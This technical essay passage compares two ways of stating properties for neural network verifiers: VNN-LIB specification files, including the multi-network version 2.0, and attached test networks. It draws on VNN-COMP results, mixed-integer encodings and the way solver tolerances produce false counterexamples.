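Verifiers commonly read the network from an ONNX file, a standard format for trained models, and the property from a VNN-LIB file. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls VNN-LIB the de facto standard and describes it as a subset of the language that general logic solvers use for linear arithmetic. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams used the two formats that year. Eleven teams used them in 2026. A competition file describes counterexamples as an "or" of several "ands", for both inputs and outputs.

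Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allows only one network, with one input and one output. Benchmark designers who needed more built it into the network, as the power-grid benchmark did with its extra nodes. Ladner and colleagues describe several others:

- LinearizeNN compares a controller for taxiing aircraft with a linear approximation, so the permitted output depends on the input. Its designers routed the inputs around the network to the output and added a linear layer.
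- Cersyve checks safety certificates for control systems. Each network already contains the controller, the system's dynamics and the safety constraints, so the specification is always just two inequalities.
- A benchmark on distribution shifts puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier. It turns a digit and a few numbers that describe a distortion into a distorted picture, so it is a trained input generator.

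Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to merging networks in this way for two reasons. A solver can't share bounds between two copies of a network once they are part of one large graph, and the merged file is not the file that runs in the finished product. Their new version of the language therefore allows several networks in one query. The following lines state the earlier monotonicity requirement, apart from the limits on the inputs:

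```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1,2])
  (declare-output W real [1,1]))
(assert (<= X[0,0] V[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] V[0,1]))
(assert (> W[0,0] Y[0,0]))
```

The assertions describe a violation, in which the first coordinate rises or stays the same, the second stays the same, and the output rises. They replace both the sorting generator and the test network, and `equal-to` declares that both runs use the same model file. For a verifier that works with boxes, however, the tool's developer must now handle the conditions that relate the two inputs, instead of the engineer. Equal inputs also remain a difficulty, because they give equal outputs however the engineer writes the property.

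The new grammar still can't express some requirements directly. It has addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or", so it can state strict inequalities and describe the disc $y_1^2 + y_2^2 \le 1$ exactly, which no ReLU test network can. But it has no sine, so the power-grid designers would still need extra nodes. It also has no absolute value, so a limit on a sum of absolute differences needs the long list of linear inequalities that a test network avoids.

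All 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track came in both versions of the language, and the tools fell back to version 1.0 when they couldn't handle something. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. Six of the 13 tools scored points in that track. α,β-CROWN had the top score on every benchmark, and CORA, which entered only the monotonicity benchmark and one that compares similar networks, earned 158 of a possible 200 points. The results show that several tools can now read such properties directly, but because scores are relative to the best tool, we can't tell from them how many of the 50 monotonicity instances any tool solved.

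Tools can also attach the specification to the network automatically. Agate, a new entrant by David Shriver, combines the two into a single model that expresses whether a violation exists. Shriver compares this to an earlier tool, DNNF, but Agate puts all the subproblems into one model. It proved 254 properties with interval arithmetic and input splitting. It also returned 955 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and it finished last with a score of zero. Shriver attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processes them, which he has since fixed. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether a single model is a good encoding.

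### False counterexamples and tolerances

Bunel and colleagues made the best-known experimental argument for working with one number. One of their datasets, CollisionDetection, contains 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Earlier researchers generated the properties by searching for the exact distance at which a prediction changes, so some are only barely true or barely false.

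Bunel and colleagues passed these properties to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable $\delta$ that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. If the ReLU's input $\hat{x}$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $x$ must satisfy

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge \hat{x}, \qquad x \le u\,\delta, \qquad x \le \hat{x} - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

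With $\delta = 0$, these constraints force $x = 0$, and with $\delta = 1$ they force $x = \hat{x}$.

Three versions of the encoding checked only whether the final output could be zero or less. All three returned some false counterexamples because they stopped at the first solution with a value of zero, which wasn't always a violation on the real network. A fourth version, which minimised the output and stopped only at a negative value, solved all 500 properties.

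The errors arise because solvers accept numbers that are almost whole. Suppose a solver accepts any $\delta$ within 0.00001 of a whole number, and $u$ is 10,000. With $\delta = 0.00001$, the solver treats the ReLU as off but lets it output up to $10{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 0.1$. If the final output is 0.06 minus this neuron's output, the solver can report a value of zero when the true value is 0.06. A search that pushes the output lower is more likely to reach a point where the real network violates the property too.

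Bunel and colleagues also gave a direct encoding to a commercial solver, which made the same kind of error. All of its errors were on false properties, so it correctly reported that a counterexample existed but returned the wrong input. They didn't count such answers as solved.

The experiment supports test networks less than it may seem to, because all four versions used the same one-output network. It compares asking whether that output can reach zero with asking how low it can go. A hand-coded list of constraints has no single output to minimise, but the engineer can add a variable $t$, require every inequality to hold by at least $t$, and maximise $t$. For the ACAS Xu rule, the solver would look for the largest $t$ with $y_1 - y_i \ge t$ for all four other outputs $y_i$. This maximum is the satisfaction function's minimum with the sign reversed.

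A correct hand-coded encoding can also be slow if its constants are too loose. Some earlier encodings used the larger of $-l$ and $u$ for both limits. If a ReLU's input is between −1 and 10, the relaxation with separate limits allows an output of up to 0.91 when the input is zero, whereas the relaxation with 10 for both allows up to 5. On the deeper ACAS Xu networks, Bunel and colleagues found that the shared-limit version performed worse, and that limits from interval arithmetic made the solver much slower.

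These experiments are from 2017, and the leading tools no longer depend mainly on general-purpose solvers. But the problem remains, because α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, with tight limits that it computes by bound propagation.

To catch false counterexamples, the organisers of the 2026 competition ignore the outputs that a tool reports and run the network on the submitted input themselves, using one fixed version of the ONNX software on a CPU. A wrong answer, such as a false counterexample, loses the tool 150 points, while a correct answer earns 10.

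The effect of the competition's 0.0001 tolerance on outputs depends on their units, which a test network can change. Suppose a rule requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1500, and a tool submits an input that gives 1499.95. With the raw score, the output is 0.05 short of a violation, so the organisers reject the input. If the benchmark's designer attaches the function $1.5 - y_1/1000$ instead, the value is 0.00005, which is within the tolerance, and the tool gets full points. If the function is minus the distance to the output set, its value is zero for every allowed output, so a tool could submit any permitted input and score points.

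VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the engineer choose how to handle rounding. With the type `real`, which the monotonicity example uses, the solver may treat the network as exact real arithmetic, and the engineer accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it runs. A type like `float32` doesn't allow this. Roy and colleagues included `real` to avoid excluding the many existing solvers that already assume exact arithmetic. Among the 2026 entrants, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when their tool runs on an ordinary processor. The ONNX standard doesn't formally define what its operations compute, so even a tool that accounts for rounding has to rely on an informal description.

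### The case for each side

Roy and colleagues' objection about the deployed file is strongest when people edit the network by hand to attach the property. If the company retrains or re-exports the network, somebody has to attach the layers again, and a mistake in doing so affects every tool in the same way. A VNN-LIB file describes only the network's inputs and outputs, so it still applies to the new version if their shapes are the same. An engineer who prefers test networks can answer that a program should attach the layers each time, as Agate does, and leave the original file unchanged. The engineer can then check any counterexample on the original network, but relying on a proof requires trusting the program that attached the layers.

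Their argument about sharing bounds is plausible, because the difference between two copies of a neuron can be much smaller than the separate ranges suggest. They expect a declaration like `equal-to` to improve efficiency drastically, but they give no measurements. A verifier could also find the relationship in a merged graph. In Boetius and Leue's definition, the weights are nodes of the graph, so both copies can take their weights from the same nodes. But the verifier would have to search for this connection, whereas the declaration provides it directly.

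Verifiers still vary in their support for the general graphs that many test networks need. α,β-CROWN handles them, but Bright, which came seventh in 2026, currently supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and nnenum added some support this year for connections that skip layers. Because many tools accept only ordinary layers, the designer of one benchmark rearranged parallel paths into that form, which left many weights at zero. For users of those tools, a short list of inequalities is safer.

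For short rules, a specification file is also easier to review. Somebody who knows aircraft but not neural networks can check four inequalities but would struggle with a graph of weights. The reviewer must remember that the file describes violations, so a file for "the label must stay 7" contains only conditions under which the label is not 7. Longer rules remove the advantage. The 90 lists for class agreement contain 1,620 inequalities, too many to read one by one, so the reviewer has to check the script that wrote them. A script that builds a test network is no harder to check, and the engineer can run the finished network on sample outputs.

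Dedicated algorithms are probably the fastest option, since they can use facts about one type of property that a general verifier would have to derive. But each one takes research to develop and may be useless when the requirement changes slightly. Boetius and Leue also see a role for test networks as a baseline for evaluating specialised tools, because test networks work with general-purpose verifiers.

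The most informative experiment would give one verifier the same property in both forms and compare the number of subproblems and the running time. Bunel and colleagues didn't do this, and neither did Boetius and Leue, Roy and colleagues, or the organisers of the 2026 competition. The competition's monotonicity benchmark would be a good place to start. Its 50 instances are already queries with two declared networks, so a researcher could merge each pair into one graph, attach a test network and run the same tool on both versions.
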